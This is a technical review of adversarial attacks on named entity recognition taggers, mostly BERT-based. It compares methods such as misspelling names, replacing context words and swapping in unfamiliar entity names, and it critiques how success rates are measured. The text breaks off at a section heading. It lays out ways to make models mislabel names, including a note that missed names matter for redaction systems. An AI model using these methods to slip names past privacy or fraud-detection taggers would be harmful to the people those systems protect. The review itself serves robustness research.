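"Maria Silva joined Acme in Lisbon" has four entity words. If the tagger labels "Maria", "Silva" and "Lisbon" correctly with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, but labels "Acme" as a person by mistake, the score is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 1)/4 = 0.35.

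Once a word is wrong, making the tagger more confident in the error doesn't raise the score, so the search moves on to the other names. But the average can also favour a sentence with no errors. If the tagger labelled all four words correctly with confidence 0.6, the score would be 0.40, higher than for the sentence with a mistake.

SeqAttack's main comparison of attacks uses a strict variant of this function, which does not count changes between B and I tags of the same type. In one example, changing two numbers in a sports result turned the tag of "Caen" from B-ORG to I-ORG. The ordinary function counts this as a success, although the tagger still marks Caen as an organisation.

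The strict rule can also exclude real errors. If "Silva" changes from I-PER to B-PER, the output lists two people, Maria and Silva, and entity-level F1 counts the full name as missed. The strict function does not count this change, and neither would the attack by Dirkson and colleagues, which treats a change from I to B in the same way.

### The attacks that SeqAttack adapts

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which ranks words by their effect on the classifier's output and misspells the most important ones by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting letters. For example, "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam".

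One way to rank a word is to replace it with an unknown-word marker and measure how much the output changes. For networks that process text from left to right, Gao and colleagues also compare the output just before and just after the word, then do the same for the text that follows. The attack suited classifiers that store one vector per word, because typos disrupt them more than they disrupt BERT.

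SeqAttack runs two versions of DeepWordBug, one that can misspell names and one that cannot. Both limit the number of single-letter edits.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces whole words. It ranks words by masking each one, then uses an ordinary BERT model to predict the most likely words at the chosen position. The original word stays in the input during this second step, so the predictions tend to stay closer to it in meaning. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT would rate "dog" just as suitable. Because BERT's predictions depend on the surrounding sentence, the method avoids some of the mistakes of a synonym list that ignores context.

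In SeqAttack, BERT-Attack cannot change names or introduce new ones. Simoncini and Spanakis also stopped it from replacing numbers with words and let it change at most 40% of a sentence. In one attack, replacing "standings" with "ranking" made the tagger miss "Super G", the name of a skiing event.

CLARE, described in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), can also change the length of a sentence. It replaces a word or a pair of adjacent words with a blank, or inserts a blank between two words, and then uses a masked language model to fill it. For each position, CLARE picks the replacement, insertion or merger that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It then applies these changes one by one, most damaging first, until the classifier gets the label wrong.

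SeqAttack keeps the replacements and insertions but leaves out the mergers. It tags every inserted word O, and if the word falls inside a name, it treats the rest of the name as a new entity. This can make the expected labels wrong. If the attack turned "Bank of Portugal" into "Bank of northern Portugal", SeqAttack would label "Bank of" and "Portugal" as two organisations, while most readers would see one organisation with a longer name. It would then mark a tagger wrong for labelling the whole phrase as one organisation.

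The last attack, SCPN, rewrites the whole sentence to fit one of a small set of grammatical patterns. SeqAttack keeps a paraphrase if it still contains at least one of the original names.

### Comparing the attacks on 256 sentences

Simoncini and Spanakis ran all of these attacks on a BERT tagger trained on CoNLL-2003, using 256 test sentences. They chose sentences in which the tagger had at most 10% of the entities wrong to begin with, so very few of the errors after an attack were there before it. Each attack had up to 120 seconds per sentence, and one wrong entity was enough for success:

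| Attack | Sentences fooled | Entities wrong in fooled sentences | Words changed | Precision after attack | Recall after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, names allowed | 78% | 64% | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| BERT-Attack | 44% | 20% | 22% | 72% | 88% |
| CLARE | 37% | 56% | 70% | 78% | 81% |
| DeepWordBug, names barred | 27% | 24% | 18% | 86% | 92% |
| SCPN | 18% | 58% | 66% | 90% | 92% |

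(Simoncini and Spanakis head the precision column "accuracy", but its harmonic mean with recall gives their F1 scores, so it is almost certainly precision.)

DeepWordBug's success came mostly from misspelling the names. When it could change only the context, its success rate fell from 78% to 27%, and raising the limit from 5 edits to 30 increased it only to 30%. Simoncini and Spanakis consider its output too ungrammatical to resemble real text and prefer the word-level attacks. BERT-Attack added an average of 0.26 grammar errors per sentence, compared with 1.4 for DeepWordBug when it could misspell names.

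They judge SCPN's paraphrases to be poor as well, probably because its grammatical patterns do not suit the sentences in CoNLL-2003. On average, the successful paraphrases were only 59% similar to the originals.

BERT-Attack fooled the tagger on more sentences, but CLARE harmed the tagging more in each sentence where it succeeded, and the tagger's F1 was 79% after either attack. CLARE changed 70% of the words and BERT-Attack changed 22%, yet their similarity scores were close, at 86% for CLARE and 84% for BERT-Attack.

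The two attacks also caused different kinds of error. After BERT-Attack, the tagger's precision was much lower than its recall. For every 100 real names, it found 88 but reported about 122 names, so about 34 of those reported were false. Only about a dozen of these are likely to be garbled versions of the 12 names it missed. Most of the others must be names reported where there were none, an error that SeqAttack's goal function ignores and the search produced as a side effect. Some may not be errors but what Yang and colleagues call label shift, because BERT may have proposed real names that SeqAttack failed to filter out.

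### Why success rates do not transfer between papers

CLARE was the stronger attack on classifiers. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' comparison on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, CLARE fooled BERT on 79.1% of the texts, while BERT-Attack fooled it on 63.4%. The reversal on NER may have several causes. SeqAttack's version of CLARE has no mergers. CLARE also tests many candidates at every position before it makes its first change, so a limit of 512 calls to the model probably hurts it more than BERT-Attack. The difference on NER is also only about 18 sentences out of 256, so another sample might have given a different order.

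The same attack on the same dataset can have very different success rates. BERT-Attack's 63.4% on AG News comes from the CLARE paper. In the original experiments by Li, Ma and colleagues, BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 10.6%, a success rate of 89%, but it changed 15.4% of the words, about twice as many as in the CLARE paper. According to TextAttack's documentation, when the constraints differ, a higher success rate may come from a better search, better replacements or looser constraints.

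SeqAttack's results are even harder to compare with those of Dirkson and colleagues, although both attacked BERT on CoNLL-2003, because BERT-Attack's 44% is a share of sentences and Dirkson and colleagues' 36.3% is a share of entities. In the sentences where BERT-Attack succeeded, BERT got only 20% of the entities wrong. Multiplying 44% by 20% suggests that the attack caused errors on about 9% of all entities, which roughly fits the fall in recall from 99% to 88%. By the same calculation, CLARE caused errors on about 21%.

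These figures are still not equivalent to the 36.3%, which leaves out partly found names. Dirkson and colleagues' attack also had an advantage because it wrote a new sentence for every entity and could call the model without limit, while SeqAttack had to damage all the names in a sentence with one set of changes. It is therefore unclear which attack was better. Both groups tested BERT models of about 110 million parameters, and their rates may not hold for the much larger language models released since.

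### A search that sees only tags

Both groups relied on the tagger's scores. But in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, Walkowiak (2025) adapted the method of Dirkson and colleagues to two Polish taggers that return only tags. Liner2 is a CRF that uses hand-designed features such as word shape, grammar and dictionary entries. WiNER is built on a Polish version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Both sort names into 62 types. Walkowiak tested them on two datasets, KPWr (Polish blogs, science and legal texts) and CEN (economic texts).

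Without scores, the attack masks each word outside the names and counts how many entities in the output change. A word's importance is that number plus one. Every word whose masking changes no entities gets a 1, so there are probably many ties, and the order within a tie is uninformative. The attack replaces one context word at a time with a near neighbour from a set of Polish word vectors and discards sentences that differ too much from the original. Walkowiak also ran an entity attack, which replaced one name at a time.

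The context attack made five altered sentences for each name, and Walkowiak averaged the results, whereas Dirkson and colleagues kept only the most damaging replacement. The Polish figures therefore describe typical damage rather than the worst an attacker could do. In the table, the share of names with an error is the sum of the rates that Walkowiak reports for names missed completely, found in part, or found with the wrong type:

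| Tagger and dataset | F1: original / context attack / entity attack | Names with an error: original / context attack / entity attack |
|---|---|---|
| Liner2, KPWr | 86 / 84 / 76 | 53% / 58% / 43% |
| WiNER, KPWr | 89 / 85 / 71 | 29% / 34% / 37% |
| Liner2, CEN | 88 / 86 / 76 | 42% / 59% / 49% |
| WiNER, CEN | 92 / 91 / 75 | 14% / 26% / 30% |

Walkowiak concludes that the older CRF design is more robust, because WiNER lost more F1 under the entity attack and ended up below Liner2. The context attack does not support this conclusion, since WiNER still had the higher F1 on both datasets after that attack.

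The F1 scores are also a poor guide because they count every word, including the many words outside any name. Liner2 scored 86 on the unaltered KPWr text but got more than half of the names wrong. WiNER got a smaller share of names wrong than Liner2 in every condition, attacked or not. The difference is largest for names missed completely, which matter most when a system has to remove names from documents. After the entity attack on KPWr, WiNER missed 9% of the names and Liner2 missed 22%.

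These shares may not be comparable before and after an attack. Liner2's errors on KPWr fell from 53% to 43% under the entity attack, and it is hard to see how replacing names could have helped it. The two averages probably cover different mixtures of sentences, since a sentence with many names produces many altered versions and some names have no suitable replacement. The standard deviations after the attacks are also about as large as the averages.

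One remedy is to compute the baseline only on texts that the attack can alter. *PiMRef* (2025), which describes a detector for targeted phishing emails, does this when testing the tagger that finds the identities mentioned in an email. The test uses DeepWordBug to misspell the identities and BAE, a relative of BERT-Attack, to insert a word before them. BAE cannot always find a meaningful word to insert, so each attack has its own baseline.

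## Replacing the names: do taggers read the context or remember entities?

In 2021 two groups found that entity attacks, which replace the names in a sentence, caused far more errors than context attacks, which change the words around them. *RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) replaced almost every name in a standard test set once. Dirkson and colleagues tried up to 50 replacements for each name and kept one that caused an error. Both groups concluded that taggers depend heavily on names from their training data, but their experiments don't rule out other explanations.

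### How RockNER changes a text

RockNER starts from the OntoNotes test set, which contains 7,433 names, not counting values such as dates. The program BLINK links each name to its entry in Wikidata, a database of people, places and things. RockNER then looks up the entry's class and collects its other members. "Beijing", for example, is a "big city" in Wikidata, and so is "Bari" in Italy. For people, RockNER combines first, middle and last names at random.

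Lin and colleagues corrected the classes by hand. They then gave the taggers each name on its own, as if it were a whole sentence, and kept only the names that the taggers mislabelled. This left 279,290 names. RockNER replaces each original name with a random one of the same class from this set.

The replacement names are much less familiar than the originals. In the original test set, 76% of the distinct words in names of countries, cities and states also occur in such names in the training text. After the replacement, only 17% do.

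RockNER also has a context attack. It hides up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and uses BERT to fill the gaps from left to right. It chooses from the words BERT ranks between 100 and 200, which should be unusual but still grammatical. It makes several versions of each sentence and keeps those that lower the performance of a BiLSTM-CRF, the weakest of the six taggers in the study.

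### Results on OntoRock

The altered test set is called OntoRock. All six taggers lost far more F1 to new names than to new contexts:

| Tagger | Original text | New names | New contexts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
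| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Taggers that did better on the original text also did better on the altered text. Those built on pre-trained language models were the most robust, mainly because they handled the new names better. But even the strongest, RoBERTa-CRF, lost 29 points when only the names changed.

RoBERTa-CRF labelled 62.6% of the replaced names exactly right. It gave 14.3% the wrong type, missed 10.8% completely and gave 9.3% the right type with the wrong boundaries. For the remaining 3.1%, both type and boundaries were wrong.

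Lin and colleagues compare these shares with results for "unattacked" names. They describe this as a comparison between the original and altered test sets, but the "unattacked" names are probably only the 494 that RockNER left unreplaced. The tagger got 86.4% of the "unattacked" names right, whereas it found 91.8% of the names in the original test set, and every share in the "unattacked" column corresponds to a whole number of names out of 494. This small group may not be typical.

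Among type errors, the largest change was for natural places, such as mountains and rivers, which RoBERTa-CRF mislabelled as countries, cities or states 30 percentage points more often than before. The test set has only 179 natural places, so this is roughly 50 names.

The new names and the new contexts also caused errors on mostly different entities. Lin and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of 0.04 between the two sets of errors, which means that about 4% of the entities wrong under at least one attack were wrong under both. They conclude that the two attacks target different weaknesses.

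A value this low is less telling than it looks, because the context attack caused so few errors. New names lowered RoBERTa-CRF's recall by 28.1 points and new contexts lowered it by 4.8. Counting only these additional errors, the similarity could not exceed 4.8/28.1, or 0.17, even if every entity that failed in a new context also failed with a new name. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, it would be about 0.05. The reported 0.04 is thus close to what chance would produce. (If the count included errors on the original text, chance would give about 0.11.)

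### Fifty attempts at each name

Dirkson and colleagues took their replacements from the datasets. For each entity that BERT labelled correctly, their attack randomly picks 50 entities of the same type and discards any that change the sentence's meaning too much, using the same similarity threshold as their context attack. The attack succeeds if any of the remaining replacements fools the tagger.

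The attack that replaces names succeeded on 97.5% of the entities in CoNLL-2003, compared with 36.3% for the context attack. BioBERT and SciBERT, models for scientific text, did no better than ordinary BERT on the medical datasets, where the attack succeeded on over 99% of entities. The new names did little harm to grammar. Three of the four human raters gave the altered sentences almost the same marks as the originals, while the fourth lowered the average from 4.43 to 3.85.

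A success rate of 97.5% may seem to conflict with OntoRock, where RoBERTa-CRF still labelled most of the new names correctly. But an attack with 50 attempts can succeed almost every time even if each attempt usually fails. If a random name fools the tagger with probability p, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If a tagger mislabels each replacement name independently with probability p = 0.07, an attack that tries 50 names for an entity has a probability of 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%, of causing at least one error. The attack would therefore succeed on nearly every entity, even though the tagger labels 93% of replacement names correctly.

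In reality p varies from sentence to sentence, which makes 7% a minimum for the average. Suppose p were 14% in half of the sentences and zero in the rest. The average would still be 7%, but the attack could not succeed on more than half of the entities. The average would also have to be higher if the similarity threshold left fewer than 50 names to try. The same calculation gives a minimum for each dataset:

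| Dataset | Entities fooled within 50 attempts | Lowest average failure rate per name |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 97.5% | 7.1% |
| W-NUT 2017 | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| NCBI disease | 99.2% | 9.2% |
| BC5CDR | 99.4% | 9.7% |

The true averages could be much higher, since a success rate near 100% reveals little about how often a single name fails.

The 97.5% is a worst-case figure, which matters when someone can choose the name, as a fraudster can when inventing a company. A hospital that wants to know how many of its patients' names a tagger will miss needs the average case, because those names were not chosen to fool the tagger. The earlier tests with names from different countries measured something close to the average case. OntoRock falls between the two because it gives each name only one random replacement, but draws it from a list of difficult names.

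### Is it memory?

Lin and colleagues argue that a tagger that can infer an entity's type from its context should handle a new name of the same type. Because new names hurt performance much more than new contexts did, they conclude that taggers tend to memorise entity patterns instead of reasoning from the context. Dirkson and colleagues similarly infer that models depend strongly on names they have already seen.

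RockNER's filter makes the performance drop from new names look larger than it would be for names picked at random. Suppose a tagger mislabels 20% of names when they are given without a sentence. When the names appear in a sentence, it mislabels 37% of these difficult names and 5% of the others. A random name would then cause an error about 11% of the time (0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 5%), but a test that used only the difficult names would report 37%.

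The filter also provides evidence that taggers use context. If RoBERTa-CRF mislabels a name on its own but labels it correctly in a sentence, it must have used the rest of the sentence. This may have happened with most of the replaced names, since the tagger got 62.6% of them right. The exact share is uncertain because Lin and colleagues do not say whether every tagger had to fail on a name, or whether the filter also covered the names of people. A single name is also an unusual input for a tagger trained on full sentences, and the tagger may have mislabelled some names only for that reason.

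RockNER also attacks the context less strongly than the names. It replaced 93% of the names but only about 10% of all the words in the text, or roughly two words per sentence. It did not look for the words that mattered most to each entity, and it chose the altered sentences for their effect on the BiLSTM-CRF, not on the other five taggers. The search by Dirkson and colleagues targeted the most important words and caused more than a third of the entities to be labelled completely wrong without changing any names.

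Even if the two attacks were equally strong, a small drop in performance from new contexts would be hard to interpret. "Maria Silva entered Acme" and "Maria Silva joined Acme" both suggest that Acme is an organisation or a place. A tagger that ignores the verb will give both sentences the same tags, but a tagger that uses the verb may do so too. A test can only distinguish the two taggers if it changes what the context implies about the name, and context attacks are designed to avoid such changes so that the original labels stay correct.

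Some of the errors on new names have little to do with memory. In one OntoRock sentence, someone works on the 12th floor of "Jim Henson Company Lot". The whole name is a facility, but RoBERTa-CRF marked "Jim Henson Company" as an organisation. In another, "Danish Realm" replaces "China" without the article it needs, and the tagger marked only "Danish", as a nationality. The difficulty in both sentences is that one name contains another. The phrase "a host of Beijing Tiyu Guangbo", in which the new name replaced that of a radio station, better supports Lin and colleagues' argument. The tagger labelled the station as a person, although "a host of" is rarely followed by a person's name.

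The names that Dirkson and colleagues used have a different problem, because they match the original names only in broad type. In one case, "Tavildara", a village in Tajikistan, replaced "U.S.". The correct tag stays the same, but a sentence about a government's foreign policy makes little sense with a village as its subject, so the context no longer gives sensible clues. RockNER's 1,090 classes were meant to avoid such mismatches.

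Organisations in CoNLL-2003 are probably affected more. The dataset labels a city's name as an organisation when it refers to a sports team, so the list of replacement organisations should include cities such as "Philadelphia". The example sentence could then become "Maria Silva joined Philadelphia in Lisbon", where labelling Philadelphia as a location is understandable. If one in ten names on the list were a city, 50 random picks would include at least one city 99.5% of the time.

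This would fit two other results for CoNLL-2003. Nearly 79% of the successful attacks made BERT assign the wrong type, and only 21% made it miss the name. The names that caused errors were also not significantly rarer in the training and development text than the ones they replaced, though they were on the other three datasets. If BERT failed because it had not memorized the new names, they should have been rarer on CoNLL-2003 too. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that many of the rare CoNLL-2003 names may have appeared in BERT's pre-training data. That could explain why rarity mattered less, but not why the attack still succeeded almost every time. Capitalization may be part of the reason, since changing "New York" to "NEW YORK" was enough to cause errors in some of the models.

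### Hiding the name, and names that mislead

A more direct way to compare the two sources of evidence is to take one of them away. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, trained one version of BERT on single words without any context. They also took an ordinary BERT tagger and hid each word in turn behind a meaningless marker, so that it had to guess the tag from the rest of the sentence. They scored single words, not whole entities:

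| What BERT sees | F1 on CoNLL-2003 | F1 on MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Word and context | 92.5 | 96.7 |
| Word only | 80.3 | 76.5 |
| Context only | 51.6 | 73.5 |

On CoNLL-2003 the word itself was far more useful than its context, but on MUC-6, an older set of news articles, the two were almost equally useful. The context-only scores are rough because BERT had never seen the marker in training, which probably lowered them, and the other word of a two-word name stayed visible, which probably raised them.

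Agarwal and colleagues attribute the larger gap on CoNLL-2003 to the many names that appear in both its training and test text. However, they found an overlap of about 64% of the words in names in both CoNLL-2003 and MUC-6. The more informative contexts in MUC-6 may explain the gap better. In MUC-6, a title such as "Mr." precedes 35% of people's names, compared with under 3% in CoNLL-2003, where about a third of the organisations appear in lists of sports results.

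Often the context does not contain enough information for people either. Agarwal and colleagues gave human annotators 200 cases in which an LSTM tagger had failed to predict a hidden word's type from its context. A majority of annotators chose the right type in only 23.5% of cases. In 55.5%, a majority agreed on a wrong type, and in 21% there was no majority. For example, the annotators could not agree on a type for the hidden word "Florida" in "put to death in ___'s electric chair".

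These cases were deliberately difficult, so the 23.5% does not apply to names in general. But they show that even a tagger that reads context as well as a person does can need the name itself. BERT guessed the right type in about half of the cases where the annotators had failed, perhaps because it had learned patterns specific to the dataset.

Any test that replaces names at random has a problem when the context alone does not show the entity's type. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "James won the league", where the rest of the sentence fits either a player or a team. If an unfamiliar name replaces "James", a tagger that labels it as an organisation has not ignored any clue.

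They therefore built a test set in which the context does determine the type but the name is misleading. One example is "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", where Obama is a Japanese city. They searched Wikipedia for sentences with names that an existing tagger got wrong with high confidence and that a simple model got right from the surrounding words alone. A human checker then removed the 1.3% of sentences that were mislabelled or unclear, leaving 5,275. A control set uses the same names in sentences that are easy to tag, such as ones about Obama the president.

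The table gives entity-level F1 for taggers trained on CoNLL-2003:

| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 test set | Misleading names | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| LSTM using BERT's vectors | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The four taggers performed almost equally well on the ordinary test set but very differently on misleading names. The LSTM taggers usually followed the name, while fine-tuned BERT followed the context about three times out of four. All four found the name boundaries over 99% of the time, so boundaries were not the difficulty.

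Ghaddar and colleagues attribute BERT's higher score to its pre-training on predicting hidden words, which they say made it rely on context. When they fine-tuned BERT from mostly random starting values, its score fell to the level of the LSTM taggers. Fine-tuning the whole network seems to matter too, since the LSTM that used the pre-trained BERT's vectors reached only 38.3.

These results contradict the claim that BERT taggers merely look names up, although in about a quarter of the sentences a familiar name still outweighed a clear context. The test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary text, because another tagger had already mislabelled every sentence in it. It also uses familiar names in an unfamiliar sense, while RockNER uses names that the tagger is unlikely to have seen.

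### Recent news and larger models

Recent news articles contain new names that nobody chose for their difficulty. For *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) trained more than 20 models on the original CoNLL-2003 text from 1996 and tested them on Reuters articles from December 2020. They annotated the new articles by the original rules and made the new test set the same length as the old one.

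On the new articles, a BiLSTM-CRF lost 20% of its F1, but BERT-large lost only 2% and RoBERTa-large improved by 0.6%. If taggers mainly remembered the names in their annotated training text, all of them should have done worse. The two test sets share many names, such as those of countries, which would limit the loss for any tagger. Even so, RoBERTa-large's result is very different from RoBERTa-CRF's 29-point drop on OntoRock, where the names were both obscure and selected for difficulty.

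Results on the new articles do not show whether the better models read the context or remember names from elsewhere. RoBERTa's pre-training text included news up to 2019, so it probably mentioned many of the people in the news in 2020. When Liu and Ritter pre-trained ELMo, an earlier language model, on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of 2007 to 2011, its performance drop on the 2020 articles shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. Newer text contains new topics and turns of phrase as well as new names, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

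By 2026, researchers were also training large language models to do NER by copying a sentence and inserting brackets around the names. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The best, LLaMA3.1-8B, reached an F1 of 93.85 on CoNLL-2003.

Zhan and colleagues tested for memorisation by replacing the labels instead of the names. They changed the labels to arbitrary letters, such as B for "person", and trained the models on the relabelled text. On average, F1 changed by less than 0.2 points. They conclude that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. The experiment shows that the models do not need the original labels, but a model that has memorised which names belong to people could learn to label them B.

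Their second argument is that the models did much worse with only five examples in the prompt than after training, which suggests that the models had not memorised the dataset's annotations. The models may still recognise the names from pre-training, since a model can learn who someone is without learning the dataset's annotation rules.

One of their own examples suggests that such knowledge helps. In "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", an older BERT-based system missed the name, but LLaMA3.1-8B found it. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA's broad knowledge of the world, which is a form of memory. Such knowledge can also cause errors. LLaMA labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, probably because it associates the word with a region, but the correct label under the dataset's rules is "miscellaneous". Wrong types made up 38% of LLaMA's errors. Missed names made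 up only 14%, compared with 46% for the BERT-based system.

No published study appears to have repeated RockNER's name replacement on models of this kind. The closest recent evidence comes from *training* with replaced names. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes taggers that find personal data in many languages. Its developers trained one of them further, replacing some organisation names with others from the same language. They interpret the result as consistent with some reliance on memorised organisation names, but add that a new name may also fit its sentence badly.

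## Attacks on the most informative context words, and when they change the right answer

The 2021 searches found influential context words by deleting one word at a time and measuring how the tagger's scores changed. In 2023, two groups tried to identify these words in advance, using grammar or gradients. Both attacks target the words that are most informative about a name, so it is harder to be sure that the original tags are still right after an attack.

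### Five ways to choose words and two ways to replace them

Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, start from the observation that some context words are better evidence than others. In their example, "rackets" reveals more than "tournament" about what kind of entity "Wilson" is. Chen and colleagues published the work at a workshop in 2024. They compared five ways of choosing context words on a BERT tagger:

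| Method | Words it chooses | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any words outside the names | One of the two most damaging, but lowers sentence similarity more |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Least damaging in most cases |
| Dependency links | Words above or below a name in the sentence's grammatical tree | Effective when few words change, weaker when many do |
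| Noun chunks | Words in noun phrases close to a name | No separate finding |
| Gradient | Words that interact most with a name inside the model | One of the two most damaging |

The gradient method uses Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed from an older technique, Integrated Gradients. The older technique divides a model's score among the parts of its input. Let F be the score, x the vectors of the real sentence and x′ a neutral starting point, such as all zeros. The share of entry i is

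IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral follows a straight line from x′ to x and adds up how steeply the score responds to entry i along the way. The shares of all entries sum to F(x) − F(x′). Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure to IGᵢ. This gives a number for each pair of entries that measures how much the effect of one depends on the other.

A useful context word can have an interaction score of zero. If "rackets" raised the score for "organisation" by the same amount next to any name, its interaction with "Wilson" would be zero, but replacing it would still remove evidence for that label.

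The attack replaces the chosen words either with random synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, or with words that the masked language model RoBERTa predicts when the originals are hidden. Chen and colleagues left out misspellings because a spelling checker can undo them.

### Random choice does almost as well

Changing five words per sentence lowered F1 by 10% to 20% on CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes 5.0 and W-NUT 2017. Replacement words generated by RoBERTa lowered F1 much more than synonyms did, but the resulting sentences were slightly less similar to the originals.

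Random choice, the simplest baseline, did about as much damage as the gradient method and beat the grammar-based methods in most comparisons, although Chen and colleagues conclude that their methods are more effective than strong baselines. The gradient method kept the sentences closer to the originals, but it needs access to a model's parameters, whereas random choice needs no access to any model.

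One reason may be that five words are a large part of a typical sentence. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counts 46,738 words and punctuation marks in the CoNLL-2003 test set, which has about 3,450 sentences. That is 13.5 per sentence, roughly 11 of them outside names. An attack that picks five of those 11 at random has a 73% chance of hitting at least one of the two most informative words. A good ranking should matter more when the attack is allowed to change only one or two words, and the dependency method did relatively well in that setting.

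Choosing words at random can also select small words for which WordNet has odd synonyms. For example, WordNet lists "Indiana" as a synonym of "in", because IN is the state's postal abbreviation. Replacing "in" with "Indiana" would add a place name to the sentence, and Chen and colleagues mention no filter that would prevent this. Such replacements may explain part of both the damage and the loss of similarity.

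The attacks had the least effect on W-NUT 2017. Chen and colleagues suggest that its texts are too short and noisy for a tagger to rely on context, while those in the other two datasets are long and formal. But W-NUT texts are not short compared with those in CoNLL-2003, since Yang and colleagues report that they average almost 20 words. Taggers also start from a much lower F1 on W-NUT, so their scores have less room to fall. When Dirkson and colleagues counted only entities that the tagger had labelled correctly before the attack, W-NUT was more vulnerable than CoNLL-2003.

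Chen and colleagues do not report having people check the tags in the altered sentences, so part of the drop in F1 could come from sentences whose original tags are no longer correct.

### Ranking words by attribution

In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2023) rank words with ordinary Integrated Gradients. Their attack replaces the one, two or three highest-ranked words, which can be names or context words. For a name, the candidate replacements are up to 10 other names from the same Wikidata category. For a context word, they are the five best proposals from a version of the language model GPT-2 trained to fill gaps. The attack then ranks the new sentences by similarity to the original and tests at most 10 on the tagger.

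Before ranking, the attack changes the vectors of the names. Without this step, 98.9% of the words that Integrated Gradients rated most important in CoNLL-2003 were context words, although context words make up only 83.2% of the text. The researchers wanted a more even mixture, so they trained a network to compress the name vectors E into a short code and rebuild them as Ê. A second network tries to recover the context vectors C from the code, producing a guess Ĉ. Training minimises

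L = MSE(E, Ê) − β · MSE(C, Ĉ), with β = 0.5

where MSE is the mean squared error. The loss is low when the code preserves the names but reveals little about their context. Afterwards, 81.3% of the top-ranked words were context words.

The table compares the attack on CoNLL-2003 with BERT-Attack as Simoncini and Spanakis ran it. A sentence counts as fooled if at least one entity is wrong:

| Attack | Sentences fooled | Words changed | F1 after attack | Similarity |
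|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, at most 1 word | 36% | 11% | 82% | 91% |
| Attribution, at most 2 words | 45% | 13% | 81% | 90% |
| Attribution, at most 3 words | 54% | 22% | 79% | 84% |
| BERT-Attack | 44% | 22% | 79% | 84% |

The attribution attack fooled the tagger on more sentences for the same share of changed words, but BERT-Attack could not change names, which are the easier target. A fairer comparison is on OntoNotes, where the attribution attack also ran on context alone and lowered F1 to 79.6%, compared with 85.8% for RockNER's context attack. This comparison is still uneven, because the attribution attack could test its candidates on the tagger it was attacking, whereas RockNER had selected its sentences with a different tagger.

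Choosing words at random again worked almost as well as choosing them by attribution. At the same share of changed words, its success rate was only 5% lower on CoNLL-2003 and 10% lower on OntoNotes. When the researchers removed the step that separates names from context, the one-word attack's success rate fell from 36% to 25%. If the random test also changed one word, random choice did better than attribution without that step, probably because about one in six random picks is a name, while the unadjusted ranking almost never picks one. Much of the attack's strength may therefore come from changing names more often, and only a modest part from the ranking.

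Both attacks date from the BERT era, and no later test of either on large language models was found. The nearest evidence is *FLUKE* (2025), which applied general changes, such as different punctuation and names from other places, to Wikipedia sentences. Large language models not specially trained to reason were more robust overall than the older models, but reasoning models, especially DeepSeek's, were about as unstable as the older ones.

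### When the informative word decides the right tag

Chen and colleagues warn that replacing context words at random can change the correct tag. In their example, replacing "rackets" with "guidance" changes "Wilson" from a company to a person, which makes the original tag wrong. To avoid this, they propose using synonyms and words predicted by RoBERTa as replacements.

The choice of which word to replace also causes problems. "Rackets" helps a tagger for the same reason it helps a reader, because companies sell rackets and people seldom share a name with them. A tagger that uses context well will rely on many of the same words as a reader, so an attack on those words also removes the evidence for the right answer. This will happen more often the better a tagger uses context.

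Suppose an attack alters the context of 100 names. For 10 of them, the new context makes a different type correct, and the tagger switches to that type in 8 cases. For the other 90, the old tag is still right, and the tagger gets 9 wrong. Comparing the tagger's output with the old tags gives 17 errors, but 8 of those are correct answers. The comparison also misses the two names that the tagger should have switched but didn't. A tagger that ignored context would have no errors by this measure and seem perfectly robust, although it would be wrong on 10 names.

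### What synonym lists and similarity thresholds miss

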